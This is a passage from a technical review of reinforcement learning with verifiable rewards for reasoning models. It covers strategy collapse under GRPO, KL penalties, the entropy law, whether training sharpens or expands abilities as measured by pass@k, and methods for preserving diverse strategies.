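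A strategy that has become rare is also hard to recover. If each rollout has a 1% chance of using it, it is missing from 92% of groups of eight rollouts and 53% of groups of 64. Training can't reward a strategy that no rollout uses, so recovery depends on rare samples or on updates from other problems that also raise the strategy's probability.

### What the KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty gives the policy a reason to keep its original mix. Because the best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, the ratio between two strategies becomes

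$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

If A and B earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their ratio stays at 3 to 1. But a small difference in reward can change the ratio enormously when the penalty is weak:

| Difference in reward | Factor at β = 0.1 | Factor at β = 0.01 | Factor at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
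| 0.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | about 22,000 | about 3 × 10⁴³ |

Differences of this size are common when the reward includes anything besides correctness. Under the length penalty that Lee and colleagues tested, a correct solution that uses an extra third of the token limit earns 0.1 less. If B is the longer method and β is 0.01, the best policy uses A about 66,000 times as often as B.

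Juneja and colleagues prove that the best policy under a KL penalty gives every option a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and they describe this as avoiding mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it allows an option's probability to be as low as 1 in 66,000. If B had that probability, the policy would have about a 0.1% chance of using it at least once in 64 attempts.

Equal rewards don't guarantee variety either, because the penalty also preserves any imbalance in the reference model. If that model uses B once for every thousand uses of A, the best policy does too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with weak regularization and equal verifiable rewards, the penalized objective's target policy tends to concentrate its probability. In that case, even a perfect optimizer would produce a narrow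 policy. Both directions of KL divergence tend to produce such targets under those settings, so switching between them does not solve the problem.

Common training practices weaken the KL penalty further or remove it. Olmo 3's developers dropped it, and DeepSeek periodically replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest policy. Each replacement resets the ratio that the penalty preserves, so the penalty does not help restore a strategy that has become less likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues more broadly that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

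### A diverse target that standard training can't use

If the goal is to remove wrong answers and change nothing else, the ideal result is the *filtered model*. It is the distribution one would get by sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong response:

$$p_*(y) = \begin{cases} a(y)/A_1 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $a(y)$ is the base model's probability of response $y$, and $A_1$ is its total probability of being correct. In the example with two strategies, the filtered model uses strategy A 75% of the time and strategy B 25%. Dymetman shows that the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of all policies that are always correct. With right-or-wrong rewards, the best policy under a KL penalty approaches the filtered model as β approaches zero.

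The β needed for a given accuracy depends on the base model's accuracy. The best policy reaches 90% accuracy at a β of about 0.23 if the base model is correct 10% of the time, and at about 0.45 if it is correct half the time. At a β of 0.01, the best policy for either base model is almost the same as that base model's filtered model.

It might seem simpler to train directly toward the filtered model, but the KL divergence that GRPO uses doesn't allow this. This *reverse* KL divergence averages over the policy's own responses:

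$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_*) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p_*(y)}$$

The denominator is zero for any wrong response that the policy might write, which makes the sum infinite. A language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so a policy that errs once in a million attempts has the same infinite divergence as one that is nearly always wrong. The *forward* KL divergence averages over the filtered model's responses and stays finite, so training methods that match a target distribution can be based on it.

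In theory, the KL-penalized objective still leads close to the filtered model if the policy can represent it. Dymetman examines what happens when it can't, first with an example of how the objective ranks imperfect policies. There are five possible outputs, of which the first three are correct:

| Distribution | Probabilities of the five outputs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 50% |
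| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% |
| Varied policy | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 93% |
| Concentrated policy | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% |

The varied policy closely resembles the filtered model, while the concentrated policy almost always produces the same output. But when β is below about 0.064, the concentrated policy scores higher on the objective, because its five-point advantage in accuracy outweighs its greater distance from the base model. The filtered model would score higher than both if it were available.

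Dymetman's second example shows such a preference at work in a limited model. The model writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The policy chooses the third token by looking only at the second, so it can't remember how the sequence began and can't represent the filtered model. It can always be correct by copying the previous token. After training with different values of β, it produced these sequences most often:

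| β | Most common sequences |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model gives 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences that copying can't produce. Some policies of this limited type come much closer to the filtered model, but the one with the lowest forward KL divergence is correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model.

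The limits of the model explain only part of the collapse. A policy of this type that is always correct can use at most three sequences, because each middle token allows only one ending. But it could keep all three, since copying the first token works whichever token that is, and the KL penalty is lower for a mixture of 000, 111 and 222 than for 000 alone. The drop from three sequences to one therefore seems to come from gradient ascent reaching a poor solution.

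Another of Dymetman's results supports this reading. A less restricted model that could represent the filtered model also collapsed when trained from the base model with a small β. Starting instead from a policy trained with a larger β greatly reduced the collapse. Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, and a 27-sequence model can't show how strongly it applies to a large language model.

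### The 2025 entropy law

Researchers often track concentration through the policy's entropy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven public models from four families with three algorithms, including GRPO, and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation with

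$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $R$ is performance on validation problems, $H$ is entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. According to this formula, a policy gains performance by using up entropy, and it reaches a ceiling of $b - a$ when none is left.

The two percentages are consistent with the formula if entropy starts at about 0.3, measured with natural logarithms. At such low values, however, $e^H$ is close to $1 + H$, so a straight line would fit almost as well, and the data are only weak evidence for the exponential form.

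Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. The change in entropy depends on the covariance between how probable an action is and how much training changes its logit. If training mostly raises the logits of actions that are already likely, the distribution narrows. In the example with strategies A and B, the covariance between log-probabilities and logit changes is 0.047, and the entropy of the three options falls by 0.051 in that step, from 0.950 to 0.900 after rounding. Cui and colleagues measured a mostly positive covariance throughout training, which fits the steady decline in entropy.

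Other work raises doubts about interpreting the law to mean that entropy is a resource that training uses up. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded models for low entropy, without checking any answers, and their reasoning improved. Lower entropy can therefore help produce an improvement, perhaps because the model more often uses a method that already works.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell faster on prompts similar to the training data than on other prompts, so a single entropy value can't describe the whole policy. Larger falls in entropy were also associated with poorer calibration, meaning a worse match between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

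The law also describes training that doesn't deliberately control entropy. Its constants, and therefore its ceiling, may change when developers add a KL penalty or raise the upper clipping limit. Cui and colleagues proposed limiting the updates that high-covariance tokens receive, to keep entropy from falling to near zero.

### Why token entropy can miss a lost strategy

The choice of strategy adds very little to the entropy of a long response. Four equally likely strategies contribute 2 bits, while a 2,000-token response with an average entropy of 0.3 bits per token has 600 bits in total. If the policy lost three of the four strategies and the uncertainty in its wording stayed the same, the average would fall from 0.300 to 0.299 bits per token, too little to notice in a normal training run. Average entropy could also fall by half with all four strategies intact if the policy came to use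 standard wording for each.

High-entropy tokens carry some information about reasoning. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that they include connecting words such as "first", "because" and "however", and that high entropy often accompanies self-checking and rarely explored solutions. But a choice between "because" and "since" may affect only the wording. *EDIS* (2026) argues that averaging also hides how entropy rises and falls over a response, and uses that pattern to distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect. Even with a better record of the pattern, we would need to compare whole solutions to find out which methods the policy has stopped using.

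### A theorem about strategy collapse

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, make such a comparison by examining how solutions affect each other during training. For each sampled response $\tau_i$ to a problem $Q$, they compute the gradient $U_i$, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises the response's probability fastest:

$$U_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid Q), \qquad K_{ij} = U_i^\top U_j$$

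The *coupling* $K_{ij}$ measures how much rewarding response $j$ also raises the probability of response $i$. Roughly, two responses share a strategy if their coupling is positive and they have nearly the same couplings with all other sampled responses. If rewarding one solution by cases makes other solutions by cases more likely but has little effect on solutions that use recurrences, the definition counts the two methods as different strategies.

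To test whether this matches what people ordinarily mean by a strategy, the researchers sampled correct MATH-500 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro identify the method in each. Couplings were much more positive between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different ones.

Their first theorem covers GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO. After a short initial period, one strategy very probably holds nearly all of the probability for a given problem, and it keeps this position for up to $1/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, a sampling policy refreshed at every step, and a response length $L$ that satisfies

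$$1 \ll L \ll 1/\eta \ll L^3$$

The proof treats the couplings as constant while concentration happens, because for long responses, probabilities change much faster than gradients do.

According to the second theorem, accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies. Huang and colleagues combine the two theorems to explain sudden failures late in training. In their account, training keeps removing strategies until too few remain to support the policy's accuracy, which then collapses.

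The proof of concentration requires strategies to differ in average advantage, and the paper argues that exact ties have zero probability. But apart from clipping, the expected advantage in its own formula for GRPO depends only on whether an answer is correct. Two strategies that are always correct therefore tie exactly, as A and B do in the earlier example. The proof seems to apply to strategies with different success rates, which are probably common, but it doesn't explain why training would concentrate on one of several equally reliable strategies.

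The predicted timing is also implausible. The main term in the proof's estimate of the initial period is proportional to $1/(\eta L^2)$, which is 0.04 steps for a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 5,000-token responses. The constants are unknown and could make the period much longer, so we can't use the estimate to predict when a real run will fail.

The link from lost strategies to lost accuracy is weaker still. For $N$ test problems and accuracy $P$, the second theorem puts the total number of usable strategies at no less than

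$$c\, m\, N^{P-\gamma}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of strategies that any problem has at the start, and $\gamma$ limits how often a response to one problem gives the answer to another. The unspecified constant $c$ may depend on $\rho$, the smallest initial share of any strategy. Since $m$ strategies with shares of at least $\rho$ can't add up to more than 1, $m$ is at most $1/\rho$, and a small enough $c$ could cancel it. The remaining minimum is no greater than $N$, which a policy with one strategy per problem would satisfy. As stated, the theorem therefore doesn't rule out a policy that solves every problem in only one way.

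The researchers checked the bound on models with 1.7 billion to 72 billion parameters, using four as a conservative value for $m$, and all satisfied it. This result is consistent with the theorem but does not show that a model with too few strategies fails.

### The warning index and long stable runs

The experiments support the paper better than the proofs do. On the 2026 AIME problems, accuracy rose and then fell abruptly with all five standard recipes the researchers tested, including two that penalized distance from a reference model. This happened with both Qwen and Phi models.

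Computing full gradients for every response would be too expensive during training, so the researchers propose a cheaper signal, the *Mirrored Entanglement Index* (MEI):

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i\right\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} \|v_i\|^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the model's output logits, and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. The index is about 1 if the gradients are unrelated and 16 if all 16 in a group are identical. The researchers measured two Qwen models on three datasets before reinforcement learning, then set the alarm threshold at 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal level.

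The alarm is extremely sensitive, because for 16 gradients of equal length, the index crosses this threshold at an average cosine similarity of only about 0.0009. In the paper's example GRPO run, the index crossed the threshold early in training but rose sharply only later, before accuracy collapsed. An early crossing shows that the policy has changed since training began, but not that failure is close. To use the index as an alarm, developers would also need to know how often healthy runs cross the threshold, but the main results don't include this rate.

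Huang and colleagues found that concentration need not cause accuracy to collapse on the GPQA science questions. They attribute this to the four-choice format, which violates their theorem's assumption of varied answers. In runs with Mesh Learning, their method for balancing strategies during training, MEI stayed low and accuracy remained stable. This suggests that losing strategies contributes to the collapse, although the balancing term might also stabilize training in other ways.

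Long stable runs are harder to reconcile with the claim that collapse is built into RLVR. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was far more accurate after 10,400 steps than at the start, Olmo 3's developers reported stable training, and Lee and colleagues' run with plain GRPO kept its accuracy for 1,200 steps. None of these projects measured strategies as Huang and colleagues do, so the policies may have concentrated on few strategies without losing accuracy. That would fit the first theorem but count against the predicted collapse. Huang and colleagues' result is probabilistic, so they expect occasional runs to escape, but several prominent successes are hard to dismiss as exceptions.

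Differences in training data may explain part of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues used sets of 4,500 to 7,500 problems, so a long run would repeat the same problems many times. They cite 2026 work by Yuan and colleagues that links diversity collapse to continued training on problems the policy already solves. In the example with A and B, B likewise loses most of its remaining share after accuracy has passed 99%.

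## Whether training adds abilities or narrows them

A model that stops using a strategy may become unable to solve the problems that only that strategy solved. Models trained with RLVR usually beat their base models when given one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts, the base model often solves more of the test set. Some researchers conclude that training only *sharpens* the base model, making it more likely to produce solutions it could already write. Others think training can *expand* what a model can solve, and that the fall in pass@k at large k has another cause.

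*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual test for whether training adds abilities or narrows them. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays near or below the base model's, training has mainly shifted probability among solutions the base model already had. If the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve in the same number of attempts, training has expanded the model's abilities.

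### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR-trained models with the models they were trained from. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They ran similar tests on code and on problems that include images. Both models in each pair got the same prompt and the same number of attempts, mostly 128 per problem on easier mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on harder ones.

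The trained models led with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

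Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO themselves and tested it on held-out competition problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. But in a comparison of six algorithms on MATH-500, all six matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256, so reinforcement learning does not automatically cause a large loss of coverage.

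Less random output explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's, and it still scored lower at large k. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which should in theory help preserve variety, made pass@128 much lower. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outscored its base model at every k they tested. They concluded that distillation can add new reasoning patterns, while current RLVR remains bounded by the base model.

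Their strongest claim is that the base model can already produce every reasoning path the trained model uses. Part of the evidence is that the trained model's solutions have low *perplexity* under the base model, meaning that their tokens are easy to predict on average. This test used only two AIME problems. Perplexity can also be low when a solution depends on one token that the base model would rarely produce. If the base model would produce that token only once in 10,000 attempts, the token raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by less than 1%.

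### Lucky guesses and checked reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would have a 64% chance of hitting the answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Real models don't guess uniformly, but pass@k counts a lucky answer as fully correct, and a base model whose wrong answers vary has more chances to hit the right one by luck.

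To test this objection, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any working. This left 18 of 30 problems, and the curves kept a similar shape. They also read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME set, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base model also overtook the trained one on coding problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck. Guessing inflates pass@k, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

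In 2025, Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are valid. According to Tu and colleagues, gains from RLVR are often larger on this measure than when only answers are checked, particularly when training explicitly rewards the reasoning process. They also caution that a valid written argument may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

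Trained models don't automatically score better on the stricter measure. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, and whether another model can recover the answer from that reasoning. It finds that rewarding right answers is not enough to ensure either. So training can make a model more accurate without making its reasoning a better guide to how it got the answer.

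### Prolonged training

Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. The ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time, using a KL penalty and periodically replacing the reference model. According to Tu and colleagues, the project reported that the trained model found solutions that sampling the starting model could not reach, and that the gains were largest where the starting model was weakest.

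Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested this claim problem by problem. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on ProRL. They gave each trained model and its starting model equal numbers of attempts, up to 8,192 per problem in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles:

| Trained model | Both solved | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
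| ProRL v2, mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| ProRL v2, other tasks | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |
| Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2, 1B, mathematics | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

In total, the second ProRL model gained 48 problems and lost 175. The two 14-billion-parameter models lost far fewer, and their net changes of 15 and 7 problems out of almost 3,000 are hard to distinguish from no change.

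The totals combine very different results on individual tasks. On hard graph-colouring problems, an earlier ProRL model reached 96% accuracy with a single attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, which is a clear case of sharpening. On a leg-counting task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and the trained model 30%. On three other puzzle types, the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. Prolonged training can therefore expand a model's abilities on some tasks while the model loses more problems on others.

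ProRL's starting model also made it hard for training to add abilities. DeepSeek had already distilled the model from R1, and it could solve nearly all of the mathematics problems given enough attempts, so few were left for it to learn to solve.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by dividing training into two stages. Early training favours solutions that already work and can narrow the model's abilities, while prolonged training encourages exploration and can expand them. Wu and colleagues found the reverse order on AIME 2025 and Minerva, where the model solved more problems partway through training than at the start, but fewer by the end.

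### Combining skills the model already has

Experiments with constructed tasks provide the clearest evidence that training adds abilities, because researchers can control what the model has seen. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every problem that needed the pattern A/B + C, along with longer patterns built from it, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the rest. The trained model learned to use the missing patterns. The base model could also write them, but it very rarely did so on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget.

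*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) summarizes a similar result that Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025. They first taught a model individual functions such as $f$ and $g$ but withheld combinations such as $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings.

Other experiments found limits. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five arithmetic sub-problems. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts, but without them it brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills. Qu got the same result with three small language models and explains it by how often a complete solution appears during training. If a model never puts the steps together, no attempt earns a reward and it learns nothing, even if it can perform every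 step reliably. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps made occasional success possible, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

Sharpening and expansion are hard to separate, because making each step more reliable can let a model solve problems it would almost never have solved before. Suppose a solution has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete solution then appears about once in a million attempts, so pass@1,024 is only about 0.1%. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem about 12% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends this kind of account, in which RLVR improves the model at sub-tasks it can already solve, which lets it produce longer solutions that the base model lacked.

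### Overtraining on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that falling pass@k can hide real gains. They say that a model is *overtraining* on a problem when further updates can no longer improve the chosen measure but still concentrate probability on favoured solutions. For pass@k, the benefit of raising a problem's success rate $p$ by a small amount is

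$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k$ = 256, the derivative of pass@$k$ with respect to $p$ is 256 at $p$ = 0 and about $4 \times 10^{-13}$ at $p$ = 1/8, because pass@256 is already $1-(7/8)^{256}$, or practically 1, at that point. On this reasoning, once a group of eight rollouts contains a single success, more training on that problem can't improve pass@256.

One success in eight attempts only estimates a problem's true success rate, though. A problem with a rate of 0.1% produces at least one success in 0.8% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is 23%. The argument holds for most problems with a success, but some successes on very hard problems will be luck.

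To test the idea, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems from the MATH training set for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Over the run, the share of problems with seven or eight correct rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, the results were:

| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
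| 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 epochs gained almost nothing on single attempts and lost 4.6 points at k = 256.

The researchers then checked whether the losses hid any gains. On three held-out benchmarks, the base model had failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once, but by epoch 20 the number had fallen to 38. Over the same run, it stopped solving 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

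Some of these changes must be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average will often solve it in one set of 256 attempts and not in another. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if the success rate has not changed, a single success has a 50% chance of falling in the later set, and five successes have a 3% chance of all falling there. Only 3 of the 38 gains at epoch 20 had five or more successes, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence that the model lost the ability to solve some problems than that it gained the ability to solve others.

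In a second experiment, they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the two harder benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from all-failed groups because subtracting the group's mean reward leaves zero. Here, wrong answers received a reward of −1 and the mean was not subtracted, so each update made the sampled wrong answers less likely.

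Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that RLVR can expand a model's abilities. But training in this experiment only penalized wrong answers, which leaves more probability for everything else, including correct solutions the model already wrote occasionally. The model could probably already solve some of the training problems occasionally, since even when it solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in about two-thirds of groups. The experiment shows that the choice of training problems affects coverage, but it doesn't establish that the model learned new methods.

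### Bayesian Boundary Gating

Chen and colleagues turned their analysis into a training method, *Bayesian Boundary Gating*, which gives each problem a weight according to how much an update might still improve pass@k. The true success rate is unknown, so the method starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and updates this belief after seeing $m$ successes in $n$ rollouts. The weight is the expected benefit:

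$$u(m) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \text{Beta}(m+1,\,n-m+1)}\big[k(1-p)^{k-1}\big]$$

With $n$ = 8 and $k$ = 16, the weights are 6.00 for no successes, 2.09 for one, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three. The method skips problems with four or more successes. It still has to generate rollouts for these problems to count their successes, so skipping them saves computation only on the updates.

The starting assumption overestimates success on hard problems. It gives a problem with no successes in eight attempts an expected pass@256 of about 97%, but many hard problems have success rates close to zero.

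The researchers combined the gate with W-RF, an existing method that gives successes less weight than failures. This table compares the combination with W-RF alone, showing pass@1 and then pass@256:

| Benchmark | Base model | W-RF, 20 epochs | W-RF, 5 epochs | W-RF with gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
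| Minerva | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.1 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Gating kept most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy and prevented the loss at k = 256. But on the first three benchmarks, its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's, so it preserved coverage without clearly expanding it. The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems. Stopping after five epochs prevented much of the coverage loss with no extra computation. Each result comes from one run of one 7-billion-parameter model, so small differences between the methods may not be reliable.

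### Problems with the measurements

Many reported gains come from comparisons in which the trained model had more attempts than the baseline. Tu and colleagues re-evaluated published models with the same checker, averaging single-attempt accuracy over 32 samples per problem. Open-RS3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, had a reported score of 46.7% on AIME 2024 but scored 30.9% in their test. Some other models scored higher than reported. The original scores used various measures and settings, so the differences don't isolate the effect of extra attempts.

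AIME has 30 problems per year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. According to Tu and colleagues, changing the random seed and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points.

The choice of k can reverse a result. In Chen and colleagues' tests on AIME 2025, GRPO beat the base model with up to 8 attempts but fell behind from 16 onwards. Even 256 failed attempts don't prove that a problem is out of reach, because a model with a 1.2% chance of success on each attempt would still fail 256 times in a row about 5% of the time.

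Contamination affects both the base model and the trained model, but not necessarily equally. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each problem and had them complete the problem and answer it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58% of MATH-500 problems but none from AIME 2025, while a small Llama model correctly answered 2.8% of MATH-500 problems and none from AIME 2025. A base model that has memorized answers may retrieve them given enough attempts, which would make its reasoning ability look broader than it is. Training may also inflate pass@1 by making memorized answers more frequent.

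Most of the evidence comes from Qwen models. Yue and colleagues included one Llama model, and Wu and colleagues included models from the OLMo and Phi families, so the pattern isn't confined to Qwen. But Chen and colleagues used only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model on which random rewards have also produced unusual gains.

The term "base model" can also mislead. Yue and colleagues used models without further training for mathematics but instruction-tuned or distilled ones for code. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *LaDi-RL* that their pass@k exceeds the base model's, but they first trained their mathematics model on reasoning distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. The starting point may even change the direction of the result. Qu reports that Bansal and colleagues found better pass@k at higher k when they applied reinforcement learning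 directly to unfinished base models, but sharpening when they did supervised training first.

### What results from frontier models can show

The studies that compare coverage before and after training did not use frontier models. The largest models Yue and colleagues compared had 32 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues' largest had 14 billion. When a developer publishes a frontier model's scores without its base model's scores at the same large number of attempts, outsiders can see what the finished system can do but not how it learned to do it. A new ability could come from pretraining data, worked solutions, distillation, reinforcement learning or tools. DeepSeek-V4, for example, combines at least two of these, because DeepSeek trained specialist models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and then merged them through distillation.

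Comparing models on single attempts doesn't settle the question either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large rise in accuracy on AIME shows that reinforcement learning made correct answers far more frequent, but this could happen even if the base model could already find nearly all of those answers within a thousand attempts.

Success on very long tasks makes pure sharpening less plausible, since the chance of completing hundreds of steps by luck is tiny. But without access to the base model, nobody can measure how reliable the individual steps were before training. Results from small models trained for a few hundred training steps also can't establish a limit for much larger models and longer runs.

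### Which claims survive

The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that RLVR sharpens existing abilities. Standard RLVR on small and medium-sized models mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, and long training on the same problems often reduces how many problems a model can solve when given many attempts. This reduction remains when models are given equal numbers of attempts and after the available checks for guessing. However, RLVR can take a model beyond its base model. It does so on Countdown at any practical number of attempts, and Wu and colleagues found several puzzle types on which the trained model kept its lead.

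Reinforcement learning can teach new combinations of existing skills if the model sometimes produces a complete solution that earns a reward. Chen and colleagues are right that a fall in total pass@k doesn't prove that a model gained nothing. Whether longer training generally expands abilities is much less certain, since the ProRL model lost the ability to solve more than three problems for each one it gained.

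## Training methods that preserve several strategies

GRPO tends to settle on one method because the most common correct strategy receives most of the positive update. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a problem. Five are correct and use a common method, one is correct and uses a rare method, and two are wrong. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The five attempts that use the common method get +2.89 in total, five times as much as the one that uses the rare method.

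Researchers have tried to correct this imbalance by changing how training treats individual tokens, the objective it maximizes, the distribution the policy should match, or the credit each strategy gets. Only the last approach deals with strategies directly, and it needs another model to recognize or suggest them.

### Keeping unlikely tokens available

An *entropy bonus* rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens:

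$$J(\theta) + c\,H(\pi_\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the average entropy per token and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus applies even where only one token makes sense, so it can encourage tokens that don't belong in the solution.

DAPO changes the clipping instead, by raising the upper limit, as Olmo 3's developers also did:

$$\text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{high}} > \varepsilon_{\text{low}}$$

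Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.3 lets a token with a probability of 0.01 reach 0.013 instead of 0.012, but it has no effect when the trainer makes only one update per batch.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, try to protect only the unlikely tokens worth keeping. They found that a policy trained with GRPO stops choosing words such as "wait" and "perhaps" in places where they are unlikely but would open a new line of reasoning. An entropy bonus did not fix this and also encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine".

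Low-probability regularization builds a filtered copy of the policy's next-token distribution. The filter removes every token less than 2% as likely as the most likely one, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A penalty, the forward KL divergence from the filtered copy to the policy, discourages the policy from dropping the tokens that remain in the copy. The penalty applies only when a sampled token is among the least likely 0.5% or 1% in the batch, has survived the filter, and belongs to a rollout with a negative advantage.

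The researchers compared this method with others on five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy, using each method's best result during training:

| Method | Updates per batch | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 47.3% | 51.1% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 8 | 51.5% | 56.2% |
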